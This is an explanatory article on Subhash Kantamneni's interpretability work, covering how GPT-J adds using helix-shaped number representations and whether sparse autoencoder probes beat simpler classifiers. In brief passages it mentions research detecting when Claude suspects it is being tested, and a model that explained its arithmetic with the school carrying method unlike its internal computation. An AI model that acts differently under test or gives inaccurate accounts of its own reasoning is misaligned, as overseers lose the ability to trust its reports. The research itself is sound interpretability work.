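# Subhash Kantamneni's research on sparse autoencoders and on how language models add

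## Kantamneni's career and the ideas his work builds on

Subhash Kantamneni is a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. His field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. His best-known work, which he did as a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a study of how language models add two numbers and a comparison of sparse autoencoders, then the field's most fashionable tool, with much simpler methods. Interpretability methods readily produce plausible explanations of what happens inside a network, but it is hard to tell which are true or useful, and most of his papers return to this problem. Almost all of his published writing has co-authors, so few of the views in it are his alone.

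### From MIT to Anthropic

Kantamneni's earliest paper listed in ML Anthology, a publication index, is a 2023 workshop paper on neural networks for nuclear physics. In 2024, he, Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark wrote a study of how transformers model an oscillator. Tegmark, who runs an AI safety lab at MIT, also supervised Kantamneni's master's thesis, *Towards AI Safety via Interpretability and Oversight* (2025). The thesis combines the addition and sparse autoencoder studies with work on scalable oversight, meaning ways for a weaker supervisor to check a more capable AI system.

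The sparse autoencoder project began as a two-week sprint under Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Nanda was mentoring a group within MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training programme for AI safety research. Kantamneni led the project jointly with Joshua Engels, also at MIT, and it grew into Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* MATS's page for the paper lists only Engels as its fellow, though the paper credits the programme for the whole project. According to the contribution statement, Engels devised the main test and ran the autoencoders, while Kantamneni cleaned most of the datasets and ran the simpler methods that the autoencoders were compared against. Both mentors also co-wrote Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long review of the field's unsolved problems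 that appeared in the same months.

In the post accompanying the addition paper, Kantamneni described himself as a master's student looking for a full-time role that spring. According to a contributor's biography from the Singapore Conference on AI, SCAI's *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025), the University of California, Berkeley, had recently accepted him into its PhD programme in electrical engineering and computer science. By May 2026 he was at Anthropic and was the corresponding author of *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduced natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal numbers into readable text.

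### What is inside a transformer

The language models in these studies are transformers, which first split their input into tokens (words, pieces of words or short numbers). GPT-J, the main model in the addition study, has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 361. For each token, the model holds a long list of numbers that it revises layer by layer. The list at a given layer is called an activation. In Gemma-2-9B, the main model in the sparse autoencoder study, an activation has roughly 3,500 numbers, with no labels to show what each represents.

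Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then transforms what has gathered at the current token. Both add their output to the list that was already there. In the notation of Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, the rule for token i at layer l is

hᵢˡ = hᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + mᵢˡ

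where h is the running total, a the attention output and m the MLP output. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the total at the final token into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Because the blocks only add, whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. A researcher can also stop the process at any layer, swap in a different total, and let the rest of the model carry on.

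A feature is a property of the input or of the model's processing that the activations represent, such as the text being in French or a number being even. Many researchers also assume that each feature is represented as a direction. Ziyu Yao NLP Lab's *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, for instance, defines features as interpretable directions in activation space. Under this definition, "French" is a direction in a space of 3,500 dimensions, and the further an activation lies along it, the more strongly the model represents French. The assumption holds often enough to be useful, but it has exceptions. Engels and other colleagues found in 2024 that one model represents the days of the week on a circle, and the addition study found a more elaborate shape for numbers.

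If a feature is a direction, a researcher with labelled examples can look for it using a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a chosen property from activations. To train a probe for "this text is about cats", the researcher runs the model on many texts, some about cats and some not, and saves an activation from each. Logistic regression, the standard choice, then finds a weight for each number in the activation so that the weighted sum is high for the cat texts and low for the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's guide to the field's jargon, describes a cruder version that averages the activations from cat contexts, and introduces linear probes as "the dumbest possible technique". They still work well, and researchers have built probes for truthfulness and deception. Their drawback is that somebody has to decide beforehand what to look for and label the examples.

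### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to remove that step. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, an old problem in the field that SAEs address. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more features than it has neurons, so it gives each feature a direction that overlaps a little with the others. Any one text involves few of those features at a time. An SAE exploits this by using a small separate network to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a very large set. Each unit is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one understandable concept.

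The encoder comes first. It takes an activation x, computes one weighted sum per latent, adds an offset, and sets every negative result to zero:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

The decoder then goes back the other way. Every latent owns a direction in activation space, and the decoder multiplies each direction by the strength of its latent and adds up the results, usually with an offset of its own, to get a copy x̂ of the original. Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss with two terms:

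loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the latent strengths)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, scaled by λ, which adds to the loss for every active latent.

A toy case shows how the terms pull against each other. Take an activation of only three numbers, x = (3, 4, 2), and an SAE with five latents, whose directions are (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0.8, −0.6, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1). Let the encoder use the same directions as its weights, with an offset of −0.5 for each latent, and leave out the decoder's offset. The weighted sums are 5, 2, 0, −3 and −2. After the offset and the cut at zero, the first latent has strength 4.5, the second has 1.5, and the other three are off. The decoder returns

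4.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (2.7, 3.6, 1.5)

which is close to the original, with a squared error of 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.5. With λ = 1 the penalty is 6 and the loss 6.5. Without the offset the copy would be perfect, yet the loss would be 7, because the two latents would have strengths of 5 and 2. So training prefers the slightly wrong copy.

Real SAEs are much larger. An SAE's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number that are active. One that Kantamneni and colleagues used has a width of about 131,000 and an L0 of 114. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways (one keeps the k strongest latents and zeroes the rest), but they make the same tradeoff between sparsity and accurate reconstruction, and all of them lose some information. In their first post on the project, Kantamneni and Engels pointed out that an SAE discards information because it describes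 a space of about 3,500 dimensions with around 100 active latents.

Training also leaves the latents unlabelled. A person or, more often now, another language model has to look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and guess what they have in common. When the guesses are good, an SAE can pick out concepts that nobody specified in advance. The lay summary of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* gives the example of the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, for which an SAE might return animals, colours, movements, pangrams, poetry and whimsy. Researchers at Anthropic also found in 2024 that they could steer a model's output through its latents, which suggested that the latents did more than classify text. Many people were optimistic about interpretability in general in this period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recent advances had opened a "tantalizing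 possibility" of understanding AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful.

### The missing ground truth

Researchers mostly compared SAEs by their reconstruction error, or by how well the language model still predicted text when the copy x̂ replaced the original activation. Both are easy to measure and improve, but Kantamneni and colleagues object that they may not track what interpretability researchers want to know. A low error shows that the latents together preserve most of the information in the activation, but it doesn't show that the model divides that information in the same way.

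The toy example already shows the problem. The activation (3, 4, 2) is also 3 × (1, 0, 0) plus roughly 4.47 × (0, 0.894, 0.447). A second SAE with those two directions and the same offset would also use two latents and have the same squared error of 0.5. We therefore can't tell from the error which pair of directions the model uses, if it uses either. Real SAEs train on many activations, and a set of directions that keeps all of those sparse is much harder to find, so the choice is narrower than in this example. Still, the directions that give the sparsest description could differ from the model's own concepts, and equating them requires a further hypothesis.

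Testing that hypothesis directly would require ground truth, meaning a list of the concepts the model really uses, and nobody has one for a large language model. Interpretable latents are a poor substitute. As Kantamneni and colleagues note, Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers, which have learned nothing, also yield interpretable latents. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found a similar problem with saliency maps, which are pictures that highlight the parts of an input on which a network supposedly relied. The maps still looked sensible, and many aspects of them stayed the same, after the researchers randomised the network or its training labels.

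Kantamneni still faces this difficulty at Anthropic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to detect when Claude suspects that it is being tested, but they concede that they cannot check the readings against the truth, because a model's beliefs are unobservable. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which Kantamneni co-authored, starts from the same problem with explanations of behaviour, since the true causes are usually unknown.

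There are partial ways around this problem. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) choose tasks for which they know the relevant concepts, use supervision to build a dictionary of features from those concepts, and measure SAEs against it. This gives a real standard of comparison, but only for tasks people already understand. Kantamneni and Engels instead tested whether SAEs are useful. They reasoned that if SAEs find meaningful variables in the model, a probe built on a few well-chosen latents should have an advantage over one trained on thousands of raw numbers, particularly when examples are scarce or badly labelled. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they call progress on practical applications the primary way to get real-world feedback on whether a technique works. They acknowledge in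 their paper that the test is indirect, because even the model's true concepts might make probing only a little easier.

### Present in the model, or used by it

A successful probe shows that an activation contains some information, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe on the activation for the number 23 might well detect that 23 is prime, which doesn't help the model add 15 to it. To find out what a model uses, a researcher has to change something inside it and see how the output changes.

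Activation patching is the standard way to do this. A researcher runs the model on "23+15=" and saves the activation at the token 23 after some layer. The researcher then runs the model on "41+15=" and, at the same layer, replaces the activation at the token 41 with the saved one. If the score for 38, the answer to the first problem, rises well above its level in an unpatched run on "41+15=", the saved activation contained information about the 23 that later layers use. If the score hardly changes, later layers may not use what is at that position, perhaps because attention has already copied the number somewhere else. Kantamneni and Tegmark average this change in score over 100 pairs of problems, using only problems the model can solve.

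Swapping a whole activation shows where the model holds information, but not how the model represents it. To study the representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark use a variation of the method from Engels's work on circular features. They write down a formula for how the model might represent a number, fit it to the real activations, and patch in the formula's output for 23 in place of the saved activation. This discards everything the formula doesn't capture, so if the score for 38 still recovers, the formula has captured the part of the activation that the model uses to add.

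## How transformers model an oscillator and add two numbers

### The oscillator

A network can reach the right answer by several methods, and Kantamneni first tried to tell such methods apart on a problem from physics. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained small transformers to predict the motion of a simple harmonic oscillator, such as a weight bouncing on a spring. The network received the position x and velocity v at evenly spaced moments and had to predict both at the next one. The researchers considered three numerical methods it might use. A linear multistep method extrapolates from several earlier moments, while a Taylor expansion starts from the latest moment and adds ever smaller corrections. The matrix exponential multiplies the latest x and v by a 2×2 matrix that gives the next values exactly. For a spring without friction it amounts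 to

x_next = x cos(ωt) + (v/ω) sin(ωt)

v_next = v cos(ωt) − ωx sin(ωt)

where ω sets the frequency and t is the time step. On a plot of x against v/ω, this is a rotation.

Each method needs an intermediate quantity, such as that matrix. The researchers tested whether a probe could find the quantity in the activations, whether models that encoded it better also predicted better, how much of the variation in the activations it explained, and whether changing it changed the output as expected. The matrix exponential did best on all four tests. It explained up to 78% of the variation, against 53% for the Taylor expansion and 42% for the multistep method. When the researchers replaced an activation with one rebuilt from the matrix alone, 18 of 25 models still predicted better than guessing, compared with 11 for each of the other two methods.

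These models had at most five layers and were trained on noiseless data for this one task. They also worked on unfamiliar frequencies, and models trained on springs that oscillate as they slow down could predict springs that settle without oscillating. The explanation generalised less well than the models, because none of the methods the researchers considered explained more than 16% of the variation once there was friction. They suspect that the network used a method missing from their list.

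### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark took the same approach to studying addition in models trained on general text. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, because its MLPs are simpler.

The idea they tested came from research on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that small transformers trained on this task convert addition into rotation about a circle. Zhong, Tegmark and colleagues named this the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) and found that some networks learn a different algorithm, the Pizza. In *Pre-Trained Large Language Models Use Fourier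 Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues reported that language models also use periodic features to add.

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on every number from 0 to 360 and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into repeating waves, showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Part of the activation therefore repeats every ten numbers, as the final digit does, and another part alternates between even and odd. A further component rose in a nearly straight line for numbers from 0 to 99.

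Fourier peaks are weak evidence by themselves, so the case for the helix has to rest on interventions. The peak at period 2 disappeared when Kantamneni and Tegmark included the number 361 in the analysis, and they call this part of their work preliminary. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later found the same peaks in a count of how often each number occurs in training text. They also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network, whose peak at period 10 was larger than a transformer's, yet a linear probe on it could not identify a number's final digit better than chance. They proved that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to work.

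The proposed formula for the activation of a number a is

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

B(a) has nine entries, one for the line and two for each circle, and C is a fitted matrix that maps them into the model's activation space. A line and one circle would trace a helix, like a corkscrew, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combination of one line and four circles a generalized helix. They included the period of 100 because it was strong in the data and because people write numbers in base 10.

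They then patched the formula's output into GPT-J in place of the real activation for a. At the best layer, the real activation raised the logit of the correct answer by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, the circles without the line by 6.83, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the nine directions along which the activations vary most, raised it by 6.13. PCA had an advantage because it works from the real activation, while the helix formula receives only the number. The helix also beat PCA on numbers left out of the fitting, and it stopped working when the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting it.

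The helix did less well on some other tasks. It outperformed PCA at subtracting 23 (7.05 to 6.16) and, narrowly, at finding the remainder after division by 2. It did worse than PCA at whole-number division by 5 (4.55 to 5.24), multiplying by 1.5 (5.16 to 6.65) and solving x − a = 0 (4.56 to 4.77). Solving x − a = 0 only requires the model to repeat a, so the helix probably leaves out something about how GPT-J represents numbers. But for addition, deleting the helix's directions did about as much damage as deleting the whole activation.

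### Adding by rotation

In the Clock algorithm, every number has an angle on each circle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 68 + 57, leaving out full turns, this gives:

| Period | Angle per unit | 68 | 57 | Total | What the total means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 144° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 288° | 252° | 180° | ends in 5 |
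| 100 | 3.6° | 244.8° | 205.2° | 90° | ends in 25 |

The answer could still be 25 or 125, because all four periods divide 100 and the two numbers are therefore at the same point on every circle. Only the line separates them, and a rough total of 120 or 130 is enough to rule out 25.

Precision is also probably why GPT-J doesn't use the line alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark closely fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations (R² = 0.997) and tried adding along it. For answers below 100, this gave the right result less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. The small circles help to separate neighbouring numbers. For example, 124 and 125 are only 3.6° apart on the largest circle but on opposite sides of the smallest.

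The model's mistakes are consistent with this explanation. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. An answer that is off by ten has the same position as the correct answer on the three smaller circles. Zhou and colleagues found that all the addition errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected a failure to carry, but errors of −10 were not significantly more common when the final digits required a carry. They treat this as refuting the idea, which is a bit strong for a null result. They instead attribute the errors to the step that converts the helix into an answer.

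Adding angles is harder for a network than it sounds, because the activations contain their cosines and sines. The identity that combines them is

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

On the circle of period 10, the cosine for 68 + 57 is 0.309 × (−0.309) − (−0.951) × (−0.951) = −1, which is the cosine of 180°. This calculation multiplies values from 68 by values from 57, but the residual stream only adds. Some component must therefore multiply, or do something with the same effect.

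### Inside GPT-J, and the missing step

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the computation through GPT-J's components. The model has 448 attention heads, 16 in each attention block. Patching 20 of them recovered 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the last token. Five others, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, send the answer helix to the output, and the remaining four do some of both.

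The MLPs do most of the computing. MLPs 14 to 18 turn the two helices into a helix for a+b, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert that into logits. The evidence for this division is that the outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly resemble the a+b helix and mostly take effect through later layers, while from layer 19 on the resemblance weakens and the outputs affect the logits more directly. The researchers also modelled the inputs to 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, as sums of waves in a, b and a+b. When they replaced the real inputs with these formulas and held all other neurons at their averages, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

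Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step that turns the helices of a and b into the helix of a+b. They suspect that the model uses identities like the one above, and they point out that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate this computation either. The gap matters because different algorithms can produce the same circle. Yip and colleagues found in 2024 that in the Pizza algorithm, the MLP approximates an integral to get from the cosine of half the combined angle to the cosine of the full angle. Finding the answer helix on the last token therefore doesn't show that the model used the Clock. The helix fitted the last token less well in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think it likely that Llama uses a modified algorithm. Their case for the helix is much stronger than their case for the Clock.

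*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to finding the missing step, in the same Llama model. The researchers asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February, even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve and could have rotated around that circle. When the researchers patched part of the activation from the month question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. *A Geometric Calculator*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, explains that a network benefits from reusing one adding mechanism across tasks because it has a limited number of parameters.

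Much of this mechanism lies in 28 neurons of the layer-18 MLP. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron adds its own small vector to the residual stream, and together the vectors point to the answer's angle on the circle for that period.

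Llama's MLPs, unlike GPT-J's, also contain a multiplication, since each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one sum from each number, which gives the kind of product the identity needs. But for ordinary addition, all 28 compute both sums from both numbers. Feucht and colleagues offer the link to multiplication only as a hypothesis, and it couldn't explain how GPT-J adds.

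### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and concluded that the models have no general algorithm for arithmetic. In their account, each important neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the logits of the answers that fit. For 226 − 68, many of these small increases combine to give 158 the highest logit. They call this a "bag of heuristics", and regard periodic features as only part of it.

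They sorted 91% of the most important neurons in Llama3-8B into these types. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that matched the type's pattern. Accuracy fell less on other problems, which is good evidence that the labels describe what the neurons do.

The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron that responds to even results as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark treat it as picking up the circle of period 2. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 looks a lot like part of a wave with a long period. The accounts differ on whether anything organises these neurons. If the neurons were an arbitrary collection, we would not expect their patterns to repeat at a few fixed periods, or their outputs to add up to a point on a circle. Feucht and colleagues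 found both in Llama, which is evidence for the helix account, at least in the one layer they studied closely.

Nikankin and colleagues have a point about reliability, since a proper algorithm shouldn't fail on a fifth of two-digit sums. But an algorithm that runs on imprecise quantities will also make mistakes, and their error analysis is consistent with that too. On problems that Llama3-8B got wrong, more heuristic neurons matched than on problems it got right, but they gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

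Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes something in between in a more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced how the model computes 36 + 59. One pathway estimates that the total is near 92. Another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, using what the researchers compare to an entry in a lookup table. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which is not what the researchers saw inside it.

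The same lookup feature is active in text with no plus sign, such as a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume would have appeared in 1960. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Similarly, the line would give a rough total and the circle of period 10 would give the exact final digit. A lookup table differs from a rotation, though, because it needs a separate entry for each pair of digits. Anthropic's method, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, describes activations as separate features, so it might make a smooth circle look like a table. The published example doesn't show whether the model uses a table or a rotation.

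### Longer numbers and newer models

Of the three models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, GPT-J dates from 2021, and the newest came out in 2024 and is small by current standards. The sums were also easy in that every number and answer was a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that a model like Gemma-2-9B, which splits numbers into digits, must need further steps to combine them.

In later work on longer numbers, digits and carrying play a larger role. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarises several of these findings. Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that store a three-digit number as one token. Wen and colleagues trace mistakes in very long sums to noise in an internal signal for the carry, which typically leaves a digit off by one. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined sums of several multi-digit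 numbers and found that activations cluster by the digit the model is about to write and, within each cluster, are layered by the incoming carry. Errors occur mostly between clusters.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that a model's exact accuracy on sums still collapsed as the numbers grew longer, even after its internal representation of the numbers had improved.

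The periodic representation appears to be widespread. According to *Close enough?*, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) showed that different model families share it, and that arithmetic is more accurate when the answer's representation follows the waves more closely. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-OSS, Llama-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-Linear. In models of up to 671 billion parameters, linear probes could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly. These tests used the representation of each number before any layer had processed it, so they don't show how the newer models add.

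## Sparse autoencoders tested against simpler classifiers

Kantamneni and Tegmark had to guess the helix before they could test it. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find such structure without a prior guess. In late 2024, Kantamneni and Engels spent their two-week sprint looking for a practical task where this would be useful. They thought they had found one in probing, and titled their post "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!"

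Kantamneni and Engels tested SAE probes, which read only a few selected latents, on more than 60 datasets. The probes beat the best of five ordinary methods 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. When the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels, SAE probes beat logistic regression on more than 40% of the datasets. A few months later, they added a note to the top of the post saying that SAE probes were not a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit after all.

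The full paper came out in February 2025 and appeared at the machine learning conference ICML that July. It used nearly twice as many datasets and a stricter way of choosing between methods. Kantamneni ran the baselines and the main tests on unfamiliar data, and did much of the interpretability analysis.

### A quiver of arrows

Each of the paper's 113 datasets contains texts labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, or whether the second half of a prompt follows from the first. Kantamneni and colleagues ran Gemma-2-9B on every text, saved the activation at the last token after layer 20, and trained classifiers to answer the question from that activation. They replicated the core results on Llama-3.1-8B.

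An SAE can have a million latents, so the researchers first had to select a few. They gave each latent a score:

dᵢ = |average strength on "yes" texts − average strength on "no" texts|

They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the highest scores and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines used the raw activation instead, and were logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees) and a small neural network, each with ten settings to choose from. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

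A practitioner with several methods picks the one that does best on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training, and then has to live with how it does on new data. The researchers imitated this with Engels's test, the quiver of arrows. They picked the best baseline by validation AUC and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the list, picked again, and recorded the change. These invented numbers show how an extra method can do harm:

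| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| SAE probe | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Without the SAE probe, the practitioner picks logistic regression and gets 0.89. Adding the SAE probe lowers the result to 0.87, because the practitioner picks it based on a validation score that was partly luck. Picking by test score would hide this, since adding a method can never lower the best test score, so even a bad method would look harmless or helpful. Kantamneni and Engels had made this mistake on noisy datasets. Once they chose by validation score, they could no longer reliably tell whether the SAE probe or the baseline would do better, and they concluded that their earlier wins were probably chance.

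Adding several SAE probes at once puts them at a disadvantage, because it gives them more chances of a lucky validation score. But the researchers had also favored SAE probes by using test scores to decide which SAEs and values of k to enter. SAE probes also did worse than baselines on average when the researchers compared them directly, without the quiver.

### Scarce, noisy and unfamiliar data

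With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the quiver selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly. This was expected, because an SAE loses information and an ordinary probe with plenty of data can find the right direction without one.

The researchers had hoped that SAE probes would help in harder conditions, so they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of flipped labels from none to half. Flipped labels also corrupt the validation data, so for that test they compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting, although the quiver sometimes selected them on as many as 40 datasets. They did do better on some individual datasets, but that is of little use without knowing in advance which ones.

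All these tests used layer 20, where the baselines did best. Demian Till, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, called this unfair. If a model represents a concept cleanly at another layer but not at layer 20, a raw probe can still detect it by combining many weakly related directions, while a probe with 16 latents can't. Till suggested testing every method at a range of layers. Someone replied that the fixed layer somewhat favours the baselines, but that they expected it to make little difference. Till is right about the direction of the bias, but measuring its size would require the larger experiment he suggested.

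SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts (covariate shift). In one of the eight tasks, probes were trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English texts and tested on French translations. A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When the researchers had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, the latent activated most strongly on English and not at all on French.

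In their sprint post, Kantamneni and Engels attributed similar failures to the SAEs' training data, which was mainly English text, so the problem may lie more with these particular SAEs than with the general approach. But the ordinary probes were also trained on English examples for this task, and they did much better than the SAE probes on the translated tasks. Gemma evidently represents something common to both languages that the selected latents did not capture.

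Kantamneni also checked whether the SAE probes were relying on irrelevant latents. OpenAI's o1 model ranked eight latents per task by how relevant their descriptions sounded. For the "living room" task, it ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and a latent for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052 for two of the three tasks, far less than the drop caused by the change of data.

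### Better baselines

The most obvious attraction of an SAE probe is that a person can look up what its latents respond to, which AUC doesn't measure. Doing this exposed a flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about AI writing.

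As a sanity check, Nanda then suggested running the ordinary logistic regression probe over general text to see which tokens it scored highest. On 2.8 million tokens, it also responded most to punctuation, so examining the plain probe this way would have revealed the same flaw.

The second case was CoLA, a widely used set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and it often looked right where it disagreed with the labels. For example, "Our love their." is labeled grammatical in CoLA. Logistic regression also found such sentences. To check the labels, the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from the CoLA label on 25% of them. In an earlier check by CoLA's creators, a panel of linguistics students had disagreed with 13% of the labels. The models' votes depended on the prompt,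 and the prompt in the sprint post also required correct punctuation, so some of the 25% may be disagreements about punctuation.

On CoLA, the SAE won one comparison. On the sentences whose CoLA labels differed from the vote, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was far more accurate than logistic regression. Kantamneni and Engels thought that a single latent has too little capacity to learn the wrong labels, which is plausible. But on these sentences, any prediction that differs from CoLA's label counts as correct. On all the sentences, scored against the vote, the methods were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse than the others where the labels matched the vote.

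The third apparent win came from using the whole text instead of only its last token. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a synthetic dataset about bioweapons. They took each latent's highest value across the text, and made the baseline by doing the same with each number in the raw activations. Taking the highest value is reasonable for latents, which should each have a separate meaning, but it works badly for raw activations, because their features are directions that combine many numbers, and the highest values of those numbers can come from different tokens.

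Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline, an attention probe. For a text with activations x₁, x₂ and so on, it computes

score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights w = softmax(xₜ · q)

The softmax turns the values xₜ · q into positive weights that sum to 1. The probe learns both lists of numbers, q to decide which tokens matter and v to decide what to read from them. On 60 randomly chosen datasets, the results were:

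| SAE probe reads | Baseline reads | SAE probes win |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen by validation | Last token or attention probe, chosen by validation | 8.7% |

The better baseline removed more than half of the wins, though 8.7% is still well above 2.2%. Bricken and colleagues used a single dataset, which could have been one of the few that favour SAEs. EleutherAI's study *Attention Probes* describes this as the earliest use of attention probes its authors know of.

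Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also reported that SAE probes outperformed baselines on safety-related datasets. Their probes used every latent, many tokens, and latents reduced to on or off, but they compared them only with single-token baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues tried reducing latents to on or off and found no significant benefit.

### What would a perfect SAE score?

When they released the paper, Kantamneni and Engels wrote, "We really wanted SAEs to win!" They thought the best remaining case for SAEs was in interpretability work, such as finding faults in datasets. Baselines could match those findings, but SAEs made the work considerably easier because the website Neuronpedia already had descriptions of the latents. They also expected their check on plain probes to miss a false cue that was only the second or third most important, whereas an SAE probe lists its latents separately.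 They called the study a single data point and thought it reasonable to keep working towards a better form of SAE.

Till doubted that the data point is much evidence about SAEs. An ideal SAE, which finds every feature at a layer with clear labels and no reconstruction error, would be extremely valuable for working out how a model computes, but it could still do worse than a raw probe on this task. The model may not represent "the second half follows from the first" as one feature anywhere, or the concept may consist of more small features than k allows, while a raw probe can combine whatever information is in the activations.

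This is a good objection to using probe scores to measure SAE quality. It is less useful to anyone who hoped to use SAE probes, because if even a perfect SAE would lose to simpler classifiers, those classifiers are still the better choice. The objection is also weaker for some tasks. Detecting "living room" needs only one simple concept, and an ideal SAE would presumably have a latent for it that also works in French.

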